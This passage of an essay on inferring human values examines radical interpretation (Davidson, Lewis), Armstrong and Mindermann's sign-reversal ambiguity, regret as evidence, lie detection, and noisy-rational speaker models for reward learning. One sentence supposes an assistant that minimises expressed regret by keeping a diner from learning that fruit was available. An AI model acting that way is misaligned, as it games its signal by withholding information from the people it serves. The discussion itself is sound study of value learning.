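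Davidson uses this to find an expression meaning "not both", which logicians write as a stroke. The sentence s|s means "not both s and s", which is just "not s", and t|(t|t) is always true. The interpreter therefore looks for an expression such that s and s|s never both rank above t|(t|t) or both rank below it, whatever sentences she substitutes for s and t. Once she has "not both", she can define every other connective of this kind. Rabinowicz shows that the test needs further conditions, since an expression meaning "neither … nor" could otherwise pass. Even with those conditions, an expression meaning "it is improbable that both" might pass.

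In his 1980 version, Davidson looked for "neither … nor" instead. He relied on the rule that anyone who prefers s to t also prefers "not t" to "not s", which is false in general. A person can prefer winning the lottery to getting a pay rise, and also prefer missing out on the lottery to missing out on the pay rise, because they never expected to win.

This step assumes that the speaker's preferences are coherent. The test for "not both" works only if the speaker ranks sentences by Jeffrey's rule, but the interpreter can't check whether they do until she knows which expressions are the connectives. Rabinowicz thinks the interpreter can get around this by trial and error. She supposes that some expression means "not both", checks whether the speaker's other preferences then turn out to be coherent, and tries another expression if they don't. If the speaker's preferences were thoroughly incoherent,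 every attempt would fail.

In the second step, the interpreter measures degrees of belief and desire. With the tautology at 0, the equation above becomes

prob(s) = des(not s) / (des(not s) − des(s)).

If des(s) is 2 and des(not s) is −1, the speaker gives s a probability of one third. The interpreter starts with rankings, not numbers, but the rankings also reflect probability. Suppose the guest would be equally glad to learn that either of two sentences was true, but would mind less if the first were false. The guest must then think the first less likely, for the same reason that few people are upset when they don't win the lottery. With enough such comparisons, the interpreter can construct a scale for probability and then one for desirability.

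This step assumes coherence on a larger scale, because the speaker's preferences over all these sentences have to form one ranking without gaps or cycles. Rabinowicz also raises the technical objection that Jeffrey's method depends on a theorem that requires more propositions than any language has sentences. An approximate version of the theorem might be enough for Davidson's purposes, but Rabinowicz notes that Davidson never addressed the problem.

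The interpreter works out meanings last. She now knows how likely the speaker thinks each sentence is, and she watches which events change those probabilities. If one sentence becomes very probable whenever the coffee is ready, she guesses that it means "The coffee is ready". She interprets sentences about less visible things through the evidence the speaker accepts for them. For example, accepting a sentence that may mean "There is a patter on the roof" should make the speaker think one that may mean "It is raining" is more likely. Here she assumes that the speaker notices what she notices and that the speaker's beliefs support each other much as hers do. Once she knows that a sentence means "There will be fruit", she can infer from its desirability how much the speaker wants fruit.

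Davidson wants to show that someone could in principle work out meaning, belief and desire together, without knowing any of them in advance. He doesn't claim that people understand each other this way in real life.

### Reading the preferences backwards

The theory starts from the speaker's preferences among sentences, which an interpreter has to find out from behavior. Rabinowicz notes that Davidson doesn't discuss how. Suppose the host writes two of the guest's sentences on cards and asks the guest to choose one. The host would naturally assume that the guest picks the sentence they would rather have true, but this would be wrong if the guest always picks the one they would rather have false.

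On that assumption, every desirability changes sign. A sentence and its negation still fall on opposite sides of 0, so the same expression passes the test for "not both". In the formula for probability, the top and bottom both change sign, so every probability stays the same. The guest's beliefs therefore respond to the coffee and the rain as before, and the interpreter arrives at the same meanings. The only difference is that the guest now wants the opposite of everything they seemed to want.

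This is the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and none of the coherence requirements excludes it. Davidson could answer that preferring a sentence involves a tendency to choose it. That is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the planner that the host can't get from the cards. Davidson could also appeal to charity about values. In a passage Rabinowicz quotes, he advises interpreters to ascribe needs and values that they themselves share, or would share if they had the speaker's history. A guest who hated everything they asked for would not have such values.

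### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis, another American philosopher, set out the assumptions separately in his paper "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what sounds he makes, and want to know what he believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer. The examples in the last column apply them to the guest.

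| Constraint | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life history | A guest who values saying "tolo" purely for its own sake |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | A guest who hates every food they ask for and eat |
| Truthfulness | Karl's community has a convention of saying only what is true in its language | A dictionary on which most ordinary remarks are false |
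| Generativity | Finite and reasonably simple rules give the meanings of Karl's sentences | A dictionary on which "tolo" changes its meaning in long sentences |
| Manifestation | Karl's beliefs, as he would put them in his own language, normally show in what he is disposed to say | A guest who would never voice their plainest beliefs, for no reason |
| Triangle | Karl's attitudes are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | An account on which the guest wants cake, but wants true a sentence that means they get fruit |

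Unlike Davidson, Lewis would first use charity and rationalization to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from his behavior as a whole, and only then work out Karl's language. An advantage of this order is that it allows for beliefs and desires that Karl never puts into words. It also means that the interpreter does most of the work of finding Karl's values before interpreting his reports of them.

Lewis's constraints rule out the degenerate explanations from the previous section, in which the diner values nothing, values each act for its own sake, or hates everything they do. They help less with the diner who takes cake and says "I prefer fruit". Rationalization favors a desire for cake, which would give the diner a good reason to take it. Manifestation favors a desire for fruit, since the diner's words would then express what they believe about themselves. Charity permits both, because cake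 and fruit are both sensible to want. Lewis intended the constraints to hold as far as possible, and he gave no exact weights for cases where they conflict.

Lewis believed that the right constraints would leave no serious ambiguity. If someone showed him two perfect solutions that differed on what Karl believes or wants, he would conclude that he had not yet found all the constraints. He acknowledged that this was a statement of faith. Any further constraint that settled the matter would be another normative assumption.

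### Why coherence is not enough

J. Robert G. Williams argues in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) that the rationalization principle on Lewis's list can't determine most of what a person believes and wants, at least if being rational only means having beliefs and desires that fit together formally. His argument uses an interpretation on which a person believes that nothing exists outside a small bubble around them.

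We can construct such an interpretation from an ordinary one. We replace each way the world might be, according to the ordinary interpretation, with one that is the same inside the bubble and empty outside, and give the new possibility the probability and desirability of the old one. The calculations come out the same, so any act that was best on the ordinary interpretation is still best. When a woman posts a present to a friend abroad, the ordinary interpretation is that she believes the friend exists and wants them to have the present. On the bubble interpretation, she believes nobody is abroad and just wants a parcel to go into the postbox. Her beliefs and desires are coherent on both interpretations.

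The bubble interpretation seems wrong because it gives her unreasonable beliefs. She has seen maps, met travelers and received letters, and none of this supports the idea that the world stops at the end of her street. The interpretation also gives her a strange desire. Williams concludes that the correct interpretation must make a person reasonable in substance as well as in form, with beliefs that suit their evidence and desires for things there is some reason to want. Lewis had reached a similar view in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), where he said that fit between attitudes and behavior would leave radical indeterminacy without further principles of charity.

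The argument is convincing about the bubble, but a rule against unreasonable desires is harder to apply elsewhere. Interpreters have to decide which desires are reasonable, and they will tend to rely on their own views. That does little harm when the question is whether someone wants parcels in postboxes, but it could do more when the interpreter is trying to identify an unusual value. An interpreter who can't imagine fasting for religious reasons might decide that a hungry person who refuses food is confused. Lewis and Davidson both allow for the speaker's history, which helps when the interpreter knows that history and understands how it could lead to the value. If the history would make either cake or fruit sensible to want, the rule doesn't favor one over the other.

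### How much the remaining ambiguity matters

Davidson accepts that several interpretations will fit a speaker equally well, but this doesn't worry him. He compares it to measuring weight in grams or ounces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The numbers differ, but both scales describe the same pattern, and there is nothing else to describe.

The comparison is somewhat generous even within Davidson's own theory. In the example above, the speaker gave s a probability of one third, with desirabilities of 2 for s and −1 for its negation. A probability of one half, with desirabilities of 4/3 and −4/3, satisfies the same equation. Jeffrey's theory allows such changes across all of a speaker's sentences at once, so someone who thinks s unlikely can have the same ranking as someone who thinks it an even chance. The ranking never changes, though,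 so a speaker who prefers fruit to cake on one of these interpretations prefers it on all of them, and a host can serve fruit without knowing which interpretation is right.

The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe includes cases where the same behavior fits opposite preference rankings. This doesn't contradict Davidson's result, because he takes the speaker's preferences as given and asks what else follows from them, while Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether preferences follow from behavior.

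Davidson would probably object to starting from behavior without assuming any rationality. If charity is a condition of having a mind, then the reversed diner is not a rival explanation of a person, because nothing so irrational could have desires. *Donald Davidson* (Lepore and Ludwig 2004) summarizes his view that people can be irrational only if their thought and action are largely rational. For example, we can call an act weak-willed only if we see that the person had some reason for it and could reason well enough to know that another act was better.

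Ellis doubts that Davidson has justified this conclusion. Davidson shows what an interpreter must assume to succeed, then infers that minds must fit those assumptions. The inference works only if every mind can be interpreted, and Ellis finds no argument for this premise that doesn't already depend on it. Ellis doesn't claim the premise is false, but without it, charity may be a sensible method that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

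If Davidson is right anyway that people must be mostly rational, we can rule out the diner who hates everything they eat and the diner who values nothing. But we can't rule out the diner who wants cake and misreports it, or the diner who wants fruit and is weak-willed near cake. Both are largely rational, since each has thousands of ordinary beliefs and desires and they differ over one dessert. Davidson himself wrote about weakness of will and thought it was real. The host can't use his argument to work out where a particular person is irrational.

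### What knowing the language adds

Most hosts speak the same language as their guests, which saves them nearly all of the work described above. In the example of the lidded dishes, knowing that "tolo" means the red dish would remove two of the four rows. A sentence such as "I prefer fruit" is even more useful because it is directly about the speaker's preference, so the host needn't work out where the speaker thinks the fruit is.

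We assume that we share a language with each other. Davidson thought that we have to interpret even speakers of our own language, since they can mean different things by the same word. If the diner counts carrot cake as fruit, a host who brings an apple has misunderstood them. But we usually discover such differences quickly, because people use the same words for many things that everyone can see. The evidence that "fruit" means fruit comes from millions of conversations in shops and kitchens, and very little of it depends on what this diner wants tonight.

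However, knowing the language doesn't rule out any of the eight explanations from the previous section, because the diner says the same words in all of them. It does let the host tell which of the eight describe an honest speaker and which describe someone who says the opposite of what they want. If "fruit" meant cake, these two groups would be swapped, and a host who assumed the diner was honest would conclude that the diner wants cake.

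Knowing what the sentence means also doesn't settle whether the diner is right about themselves. Davidson held that people normally speak with authority about their own thoughts, but a person can understand a sentence, believe it and be mistaken. A diner who grew up in a family that took pride in eating fruit might sincerely say "I prefer fruit" and still prefer the cake.

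## Assuming that people report their values truthfully

Once the host knows what "I prefer fruit" means, it is natural to believe it. We believe most of what people tell us about themselves, especially when they express regret. A diner who says "I shouldn't have had the cake" usually gains little by admitting it. They are telling us both what they wanted and that they failed to pursue it.

Armstrong, who proved the theorem with Mindermann, turned this into a normative assumption in a 2017 post on regret, the first of two titled *Normative assumptions*. He assumed that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function, and used a small example to work out which explanations this would rule out.

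### The sword and the iPhone

A person receives a gift, which is equally likely to be a sword or an iPhone. They then say either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". They have no influence over which gift arrives, so the sentence is the only thing they choose. Four numbers, any of which can be negative, describe what they value:

| Coefficient | What it measures |
|---|---|
| α | How much more the person values getting the sword than getting the iPhone |
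| β | How much more they value saying "happy" than "unhappy", whichever gift they got |
| γ | How much this preference for saying "happy" increases if they got the sword |
| δ | How much it increases if they got the iPhone |

The last three coefficients represent how much a person values saying sentences, which are acts that can be valued like any others. Someone who simply likes cheerful talk has a positive β, and someone who wants to look pleased with a sword in particular has a positive γ.

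The example allows only two planners. The rational planner, p, always picks the sentence with the higher reward, and the anti-rational planner, −p, always picks the one with the lower reward. The observer finds that the person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the iPhone.

After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy". After the iPhone, it is worth β + δ more. A rational person who talks this way must therefore have β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, which we can write together as

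γ ≥ −β ≥ δ.

For an anti-rational person, both inequalities are reversed, so γ ≤ −β ≤ δ. For example, suppose β is 1, γ is 2 and δ is −4. Then saying "happy" is worth 3 more after the sword and 3 less after the iPhone, so a rational person will say what the observer heard. If we reverse the signs of all three numbers, an anti-rational person will say the same thing.

Neither condition involves α. The person may love swords, or may hate them and, for some unrelated reason, want to say "happy" on receiving one. So an observer who knows everything this person would say still can't tell which gift they would rather have. The regret assumption adds the condition α ≥ 0, which means the person values the sword at least as much as the iPhone, and a friend can use that to decide which gift to buy.

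### The liar who always fails

The assumption still allows for the anti-rational speaker. This person prefers the sword but wants to claim that they are unhappy with it and happy with the iPhone. Each time, they say the wrong sentence and so tell the truth. As the post puts it, such a person "spectacularly messes up" the attempt at lying.

The assumption doesn't rule out a failed liar, because it only requires the person's words to match α. It places no condition on β, γ and δ, which describe what the person wanted to say, and a failed liar's words are as accurate as an honest person's. A friend buying a present can ignore the difference between a failed liar and an honest person, but someone deciding whether to let this person manage their own affairs can't, because an anti-rational person would be better off if somebody else reversed all their decisions.

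More choices help to separate the two. Suppose the person can also act to make the sword more or less likely. If they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, they seem to be good at getting what they want. If they try to avoid it and then say they are happy with it, they seem to be anti-rational. But the person now makes two kinds of decision, and they might be rational about one and anti-rational about the other. Someone who pursues the sword and says they are happy with it could still be a failed liar who is competent at everything except lying.

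A preference for simple explanations now helps. It didn't before because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The regret assumption rules out that reversal, which would make α negative. The remaining alternatives are planners that are rational about gifts and anti-rational about sentences, which are more complex because they have to specify where the switch occurs. The post concludes that if a person's actions keep agreeing with their stated regrets, they are most likely rational.

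The margin is probably small, though. The rule "anti-rational when speaking" is short, and its length is the same whether we observe one gift or a thousand. Repeating the experiment is evidence only against less regular explanations, such as a person who fails to lie about swords but is deliberately honest about hats. Most of us reject the failed-liar explanation much more firmly than a few symbols of program length would justify, because we don't think anyone could be so consistently bad at getting what they want.

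A reader of *reward learning summary*, a later post that lists the results of this line of work, suggested building that belief into the prior. Each planner's score is the average reward it would earn across randomly chosen reward functions, with simple functions counting for more. Planners with higher scores get higher prior probabilities, on the theory that evolution tends to produce creatures that get what they want. The anti-rational planner gets a very low score.

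This prior also favors one side in the diner's case. If only food counts toward the reward, a planner that takes what the diner wants scores 1, one that always takes cake scores ½, and one that takes the opposite of what the diner wants scores 0. If we weight each planner by the exponential of its score and start with even odds between cake and fruit, the diner's behavior gives odds of about 1.65 to 1 that the diner wants cake. So if we expect people to be competent at getting food, we trust what they take over what they say.

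### Where the diner's error goes

Eight planner–reward pairs fit a diner who takes cake and says "I prefer fruit". If the host assumes only that this particular statement is true, which is close to the regret assumption, four pairs remain, all with a preference for fruit. In two of them, the diner would claim to prefer fruit whatever they wanted, so the statement is true only by coincidence.

The host could make the stronger assumption that the diner would report their preference honestly, whichever food they wanted. That leaves the two honest pairs from the buffet table, and in both the diner prefers fruit. Under this assumption, taking the cake was a mistake, so the host should serve fruit and perhaps keep the cake in the kitchen.

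If the host trusts the choice instead, they will conclude that the diner wants cake and that the statement was mistaken. The host should then serve cake and perhaps avoid asking about it.

Believing what the diner says is not entirely generous, because it implies that the diner is weak-willed, or at least bad at choosing food. Trusting the choice instead implies that the diner misreports. A host who believes the diner should have some reason to think that people in this situation are more likely to choose badly than to speak falsely.

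### When people mean what they say

*Normative assumptions* says the regret assumption is "kinda" correct. The person may be speaking privately, to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed over the present, or about a different gift. One reader imagined a person with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice they make. We would learn nothing from their regret, because they would have expressed it whatever they had chosen.

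Children learn early to adjust the feelings they show about gifts. *Children’s spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes* describes how older children smile or otherwise react politely to a present whether or not they like it. Children between three and five tend to show more of their disappointment, so a smile is better evidence that they like the present.

To study this, researchers need to know which presents a child really dislikes. *Emotion Regulation Profiles Using Multiple Components and Contexts* uses a standard procedure. A child ranks four objects from most to least preferred and expects to receive the favorite. An assistant brings the least favorite instead, sits doing paperwork for a minute, then leaves the child alone for another minute. The researchers record signs of happiness, sadness and anger every ten seconds. Afterwards, someone explains that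 there was a mistake and gives the child their first choice.

The researchers treat the gift as disappointing because the child ranked it last, and the ranking is also a report. Trusting the ranking more than a smile is sensible, since a child ranking toys has nobody's feelings to protect. But the researchers made that judgment about the two contexts before the experiment.

Judgments like this make the regret assumption longer. "Stated regret is accurate" is a short rule, but it grows with each exception we add, such as "except to the person who chose the gift, or at parties, or from people who regret everything." Armstrong acknowledges that simplicity therefore helps much less here than in the sword example. If the observer has to describe the contexts in detail, a description that treats some inconvenient remark as an exception may be no more complex than one that doesn't. Armstrong still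 thinks it helps to assume that stated regret is often correct, but says we would need to understand regret much better to get the most out of the assumption.

The post also warns that an assistant relying on regret alone might merely minimize regret. For example, it could prevent the diner from saying "I should have had the fruit" by keeping them from finding out that fruit was available.

### Asking whether people meant it

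Armstrong suggests asking people which contexts to trust. We could describe a situation and ask whether regret expressed in it is likely to be genuine. The answers are meta-statements, or statements about other statements. If we assume they are correct, we can use them to decide which first-order statements to believe.

Meta-statements can also be false. The second post called *Normative assumptions* gives the example "I am telling the truth in the previous statement", which a liar could also say. Someone could vouch for the meta-statement with another statement, but that one would need support too. Labeled collections of lies have the same problem, because the labels are also human statements. The regress stops only when we decide to trust statements at some level without further support.

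Before we take people at their word, it can still be worth moving up a level and asking them how truthful such remarks usually are. One general answer, such as "thanking your grandmother for a sweater proves very little", covers thousands of particular remarks, and people with no stake in the sweaters can give it. Many of us would trust that answer more than any one grandchild's thanks. The method seems least reliable where people misjudge themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, so a diner who deceives themselves about food may also insist that they are always frank about food.

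In his second post, Armstrong suggests instead that we identify the main emotions that matter to people and their main narratives (the stories they tell about themselves and others) before collecting answers. These narratives usually contain a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, each covering many situations. Small, isolated preferences don't fit into them, and people dismiss these as quirks or compulsions they could lose without becoming a different person. A machine would first learn to recognize the emotions and narratives from human examples, then use them to interpret people's answers and ask its own questions.

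For the diner, this would mean finding out whether healthy eating is part of how they see themselves or only something they say at a buffet. The post grants that the training examples are also human answers, but argues that some questions produce more useful answers than others. That is plausible, since people may be better at recognizing shame than at ranking their values. But the method relies on people's stories about themselves to identify what matters to them, and a flattering story could make a strong, persistent craving for cake look like a quirk.

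### An observer who trusts the wrong speech

A thought experiment about an alien visitor shows what can happen if an observer starts with a wrong assumption about when people are sincere. The alien wants to learn what humans value, and she notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are calm or upset. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes humans are too, and treats what they say calmly in private as a social convention.

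An observer who assumes that people report their values truthfully finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but because they also obey the powerful, she concludes that the praise is sincere. Some people write calmly about how authentic strong emotions are, and she takes this as unintentionally revealing the truth. Public and private speech are both full of contradictions, but she has theories to explain the ones in public speech.

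If we tried to correct her, we would probably take her aside and explain calmly, which is the kind of speech she ignores. She might agree with us, because she thinks calm agreement is polite and means nothing. If we realized this and shouted our correction in a public square, we would look odd among people shouting other things. She might conclude that calm opinions are just as insincere when people shout them in public. She would be roughly right, since we would be performing for her benefit, but adding this conclusion to her theory would make her harder to correct.

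Some readers of the story doubted that she is wrong. People say things they don't mean when upset, but some also use strong emotion to say what they would otherwise hold back. One reader said the claim that calm, private speech is closer to a person's real values didn't fit them or many of their friends. Another complained that the alien is too confident, and that a careful observer would remain unsure which kind of speech to trust.

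The most practical reply was that she should compare people's statements with the facts instead of with other statements. She could pick a fact that people have a motive to lie about and see whether they are more truthful in public or in private. For example, she could ask people in both settings whether they voted, then check the official record. She wouldn't need to trust anybody's account of when people are sincere, which would avoid the regress of meta-statements.

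The test would show her when people are honest about voting, but she wants to know when they are honest about what they value. She could accept the result and still maintain, without contradicting the voting records, that people are honest about facts in private and about values in public. To use the test, she has to assume that people who are honest about facts in a given setting are also honest about values there.

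### From lies about facts to lies about values

*Using lying to detect human values*, a 2018 post, makes that assumption explicit. It proposes training an AI system to detect lies about facts, where someone can check the answers, and then applying it to a large set of statements about values. The proposal's normative assumption is that lying about facts resembles lying about values.

The post begins by noting that people who claim values they obviously lack often grimace and hesitate, just as they do when they lie about facts. This would be strange if nobody could check their values, even in principle. The post suggests that people have a model of their own values, and that evolution reused this model for interpreting other people. On this account, our own values feel like facts to us, so lying about them triggers the same responses. The post offers no experiments to support this psychological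 conjecture.

One reader objected that people who claim values they lack are mostly not lying. In the cases this reader had observed, people sincerely believed they were kind or loved animals, and didn't notice the many things they did that showed otherwise. A perfect lie detector would flag none of their statements. Another reader pointed out that even a sincere "I value animals" conveys very little, because it leaves out what the speaker would give up for them. "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative.

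Recent research on lie detection also gives some reason for doubt. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically from text. The 3,653 models it covers had an estimated average accuracy of 74.4 percent when half of the statements were lies. Unaided human judges often do no better than chance. If a detector with that accuracy misjudged lies and true statements equally often, a verdict of "sincere" would multiply the odds that a statement was sincere by about three. That would be useful, but a host who strongly suspected the diner of lying should still suspect it afterwards.

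The figure may also be too high. Only about one in eight of the reports used statements that the researchers could verify. In 38 percent of the reports, the researchers told some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, and relied on them to comply. Detectors scored 5.7 percentage points higher on these statements than on verifiable ones. For statements about values, researchers have little choice but to rely on compliance. They can ask people to defend a view they reject, but they know which views people reject only from what those people have told them.

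Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, came close to testing the assumption directly. They used 2,500 opinions on topics such as abortion, about 5,500 accounts of personal memories and 1,640 statements of intention, with roughly half of each kind deceptive. They trained a language model on two kinds of statement and tested it on the third. The model performed at about chance whichever kind they held back, so a model that had learned to recognize false memories and intentions could not recognize false opinions.

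Their analysis of the texts suggests why. Truthful statements of intention contained more concrete words than deceptive ones, and this was the clearest difference between the two. For opinions, it was the deceptive ones that contained more concrete words. A detector trained on statements of intention to treat concrete language as a sign of truth would therefore tend to classify deceptive opinions as truthful.

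In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. Several kinds of detector performed near chance on these arguments, although some had done well on older datasets. In explaining their verdicts, language models often treated factual accuracy as a sign of honesty. They can't do this with "I prefer fruit", because no reference work records what the diner wants.

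The labels in this study came from the writers' own reports of their beliefs, so the researchers also used some of people's statements to judge others. In a later round, they asked people for their beliefs both before and after writing, in case arguing for a statement had changed the writer's mind. The same could happen with values, since a diner who repeatedly praises fruit without meaning it may come to value it.

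This evidence doesn't completely refute the proposal. The model in the 2023 experiment was small by current standards, and all of these detectors used only text, whereas the proposal also includes people's expressions and hesitations. A detector that used faces and voices might carry over from facts to values better than one that counts words. But the assumption that lying about facts resembles lying about values did badly in the form that researchers have tested.

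### Discovering values or defining them

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong argues that because normative assumptions can't be deduced from observation, they are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not "abstract means of converging on this true reward". On this view, the host's decision to trust statements of regret partly defines "what the diner wants". *reward learning summary* similarly holds that people's values are underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation, and that resolving this is closer to defining values than to discovering them.

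In his second post, Armstrong considers a procedure that collects many statements about values, along with many meta-statements, and uses machine learning to generalize from them. He asks whether we would be comfortable with the result as the definition of human values, and concludes that the procedure isn't useless but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

One reader objected that this position seems to presuppose moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think or feel. A realist could accept the formal argument and treat each normative assumption as a guess about something that is already true. The objection identifies a real gap, because even if observation alone cannot tell us whether the diner wants fruit, it doesn't follow that we make it true by assuming it. Similarly, Julius Caesar either sneezed on his tenth birthday or didn't, even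 though nobody can now find out which.

However, the objection does not require moral realism, only that preferences are real states of a person, as Dietrich and List maintain. It concerns what the diner wants, not what is good, so someone who believes in no moral facts can still believe that the diner would rather have fruit.

Armstrong's view seems most convincing for values that a person has never worked out. Suppose someone asks the diner, for the first time, how many jobs they would give up to preserve a distant forest. There may be no answer until the diner thinks about it, and the answer may depend on whether they think alone or with friends, and on which considerations they hear first. If we decide to count what the diner would say in private after a week's thought, we seem to be partly choosing what their value is. This is harder to believe about dessert, because the diner has eaten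 both foods hundreds of times. If they do want fruit, they probably wanted it before anyone chose a method for finding out.

Armstrong tests a definition by asking whether it is good "according to our judgment", and he expects some definitions to fail in unusual cases. But if our judgment can show that a definition is wrong, the definition can't be what settles what people value. Armstrong could reply that our considered judgments are the real definition and that any procedure only approximates them. A realist would say that those judgments are evidence about something else and could also be mistaken.

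The disagreement affects what a host should do after choosing an assumption. If the assumption defines what the diner wants, and everyone accepts that definition, a host who follows it correctly can't serve the wrong food. If the diner's preference is a separate fact, the host can apply the agreed method correctly and still serve the wrong food, so it would be worth watching whether the diner seems to enjoy the fruit.

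## Modelling an utterance as a choice of words

A host who assumes that people report their values truthfully still doesn't know how much weight to give one remark, and has to make an exception whenever a guest is just being polite. Another approach is to treat speaking as an action and model how a person with given values would choose what to say. Such a speaker model is a formal rule that gives the probability of each utterance for each set of values the speaker might have. With this model, the host can treat "I prefer fruit" like any other evidence and give more credence to the values that would make a guest likely to say it.

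The usual speaker model applies noisy rationality to words:

P(u | R) = exp(β·U(u, R)) / Σ exp(β·U(u′, R)),

where the sum runs over everything the speaker could have said. U(u, R) is how well the utterance u serves a speaker with reward function R, and β is how reliably the speaker picks the better utterance. When β is 0 they speak at random, and when it is very large they almost always say whatever serves them best. The formula is a planner for speech, so a host who adopts it has made a normative assumption.

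### What the formula needs

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula of this kind covers many sorts of behavior from which a robot might learn what people want. To use it, a researcher has to supply the options the person was choosing from, a "grounding function" that maps each option to its effects, and β. For example, a person can switch a robot off, which keeps it where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop.

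When a person gives an instruction, the options are all the instructions they might have given. The grounding function maps each one to the behaviors consistent with it, usually treating those behaviors as equally likely. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said "Stay still", so a robot that considers the alternatives will infer that it should move.

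The host doesn't know what else the diner considered saying. Suppose the diner says "Fruit, please" but would rather eat nothing. If "Nothing, thanks" would have offended the cook, the diner was choosing between fruit and cake, and the request shows only that they dislike fruit less than cake. A host who thinks the diner felt free to decline will wrongly conclude that they want fruit. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

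The choice of effects also rules out some explanations of an utterance in advance. Jeon and colleagues attach rewards to what the robot does, and none to the words. Nobody in their model says "I prefer fruit" for its own sake, or to seem healthy, unless the researcher adds the listener's good opinion to the effects. Leaving that out seems reasonable when someone is instructing a vacuum cleaner, but less so when the speaker is a dinner guest who may want to make a good impression.

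### Strong preferences and careless speakers

If an utterance matters only through its effects, U scales with R, so doubling every reward doubles the value of every utterance. More generally, for any number c other than 0,

β·U(u, R) = (β/c)·U(u, cR).

Speech depends only on this product, so a change in R can cancel a change in β. Suppose the diner can say "Fruit, please" or "Cake, please" and gets what they ask for:

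| Value of fruit | Value of cake | β | Chance of "Fruit, please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | 88% |

In each row, the chance is e² / (e² + 1). The diners in the top two rows both prefer fruit, but one cares twice as much and is half as reliable. A host with one guest can ignore the difference, but a host with two guests and one portion of fruit can't tell who wants it more, because the guest who asks for it more consistently may just be the more careful speaker. The same problem arises within one person if their reliability varies by topic. A diner who asks for tea over coffee 73 percent of the time seems to care half as much about drinks as about dessert, but may care equally about both and be less careful when ordering drinks.

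The bottom row is another case of sign reversal, in which the diner prefers cake but tends to ask for the food they like less. Researchers exclude this case when they define β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for instance, lets β take any value from 0 upward. This only assumes that people don't tend to choose words that defeat their own purposes, which is a mild assumption. But the host can't infer it from the diner's requests, because they fit a negative β equally well, so the host has to assume it from the start.

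The trade-off changes if the speaker wants the listener to know the truth. U can then be the logarithm of the probability that a literal-minded listener would give to the speaker's actual values after hearing the utterance. Doubling R may now change what the speaker says, since "I love fruit" may become more accurate than "I quite like fruit". The reversal remains, though. Suppose the literal-minded listener becomes 90 percent confident of whatever a sentence says. With β at 1, a diner who wants fruit says "I prefer fruit" 90 percent of the time. With β at −1, a diner who wants cake says "I prefer fruit" just as often, because it is the more misleading sentence. In this model, assuming that β is positive therefore amounts to assuming that people are truthful.

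Researchers can estimate β if they already know R. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) propose a calibration phase in which they give a person a goal, ask for feedback that serves it, and find the β that best fits the responses. Their experiments used four goals with five responses each. The fitted β gave better estimates of unknown rewards than setting β to 1, even when people's behavior had systematic biases.

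They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the host thinks the diner values either fruit at 1 and cake at 0, or the reverse. If the diner prefers fruit but once asks for cake by mistake, a host who assumes β is 1 will multiply the odds that the diner prefers cake by 2.7, while a host who assumes β is 5 will multiply them by 148.

A host could estimate both the size and the sign of the diner's β by giving them a point for every piece of fruit they obtain and counting how often they ask for it. This estimate would only apply to requests that earn points. To use it at dinner, the host must assume that people express their own wishes as reliably as they pursue goals someone has assigned them. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a researcher could also fit β without a known goal by averaging over possible rewards. The estimate would then depend on how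 likely the researcher thought each reward was beforehand.

### Telling a tourist which mushroom to pick

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested a speaker model on people's choices of words. They drew on the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener works out what a speaker means by asking why they chose those words. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", a literal listener accepts that she may have eaten all of them. A pragmatic listener reasons that she would have said "all" if she had eaten them all, and concludes that she left some.

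Participants played a guide advising tourists who were picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depended on its color and on whether it was spotted, striped or solid. The guide could give an instruction, which named a mushroom to pick, or a description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1". Each tourist would visit a patch of three mushrooms that the guide could see, and then zero, one or three patches that the guide couldn't. An instruction helps most at the visible patch, but a description is also useful at later ones. The speaker model therefore combines the tourist's expected reward at the visible patch with the expected reward at the others, using weights that depend on how many patches the tourist will visit.

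The researchers recruited 119 people and kept the 99 who passed their checks, each of whom advised 28 tourists. As the model predicted, participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to the rest. The researchers then had several simulated listeners infer the mushrooms' values from the 2,772 utterances, and measured how well each would do at patches it had not seen:

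| Listener | Average reward at new patches |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes that every tourist visits one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes that every tourist visits four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the speaker was told about | 0.93 |
| Infers the number of patches from the utterance | 0.94 |

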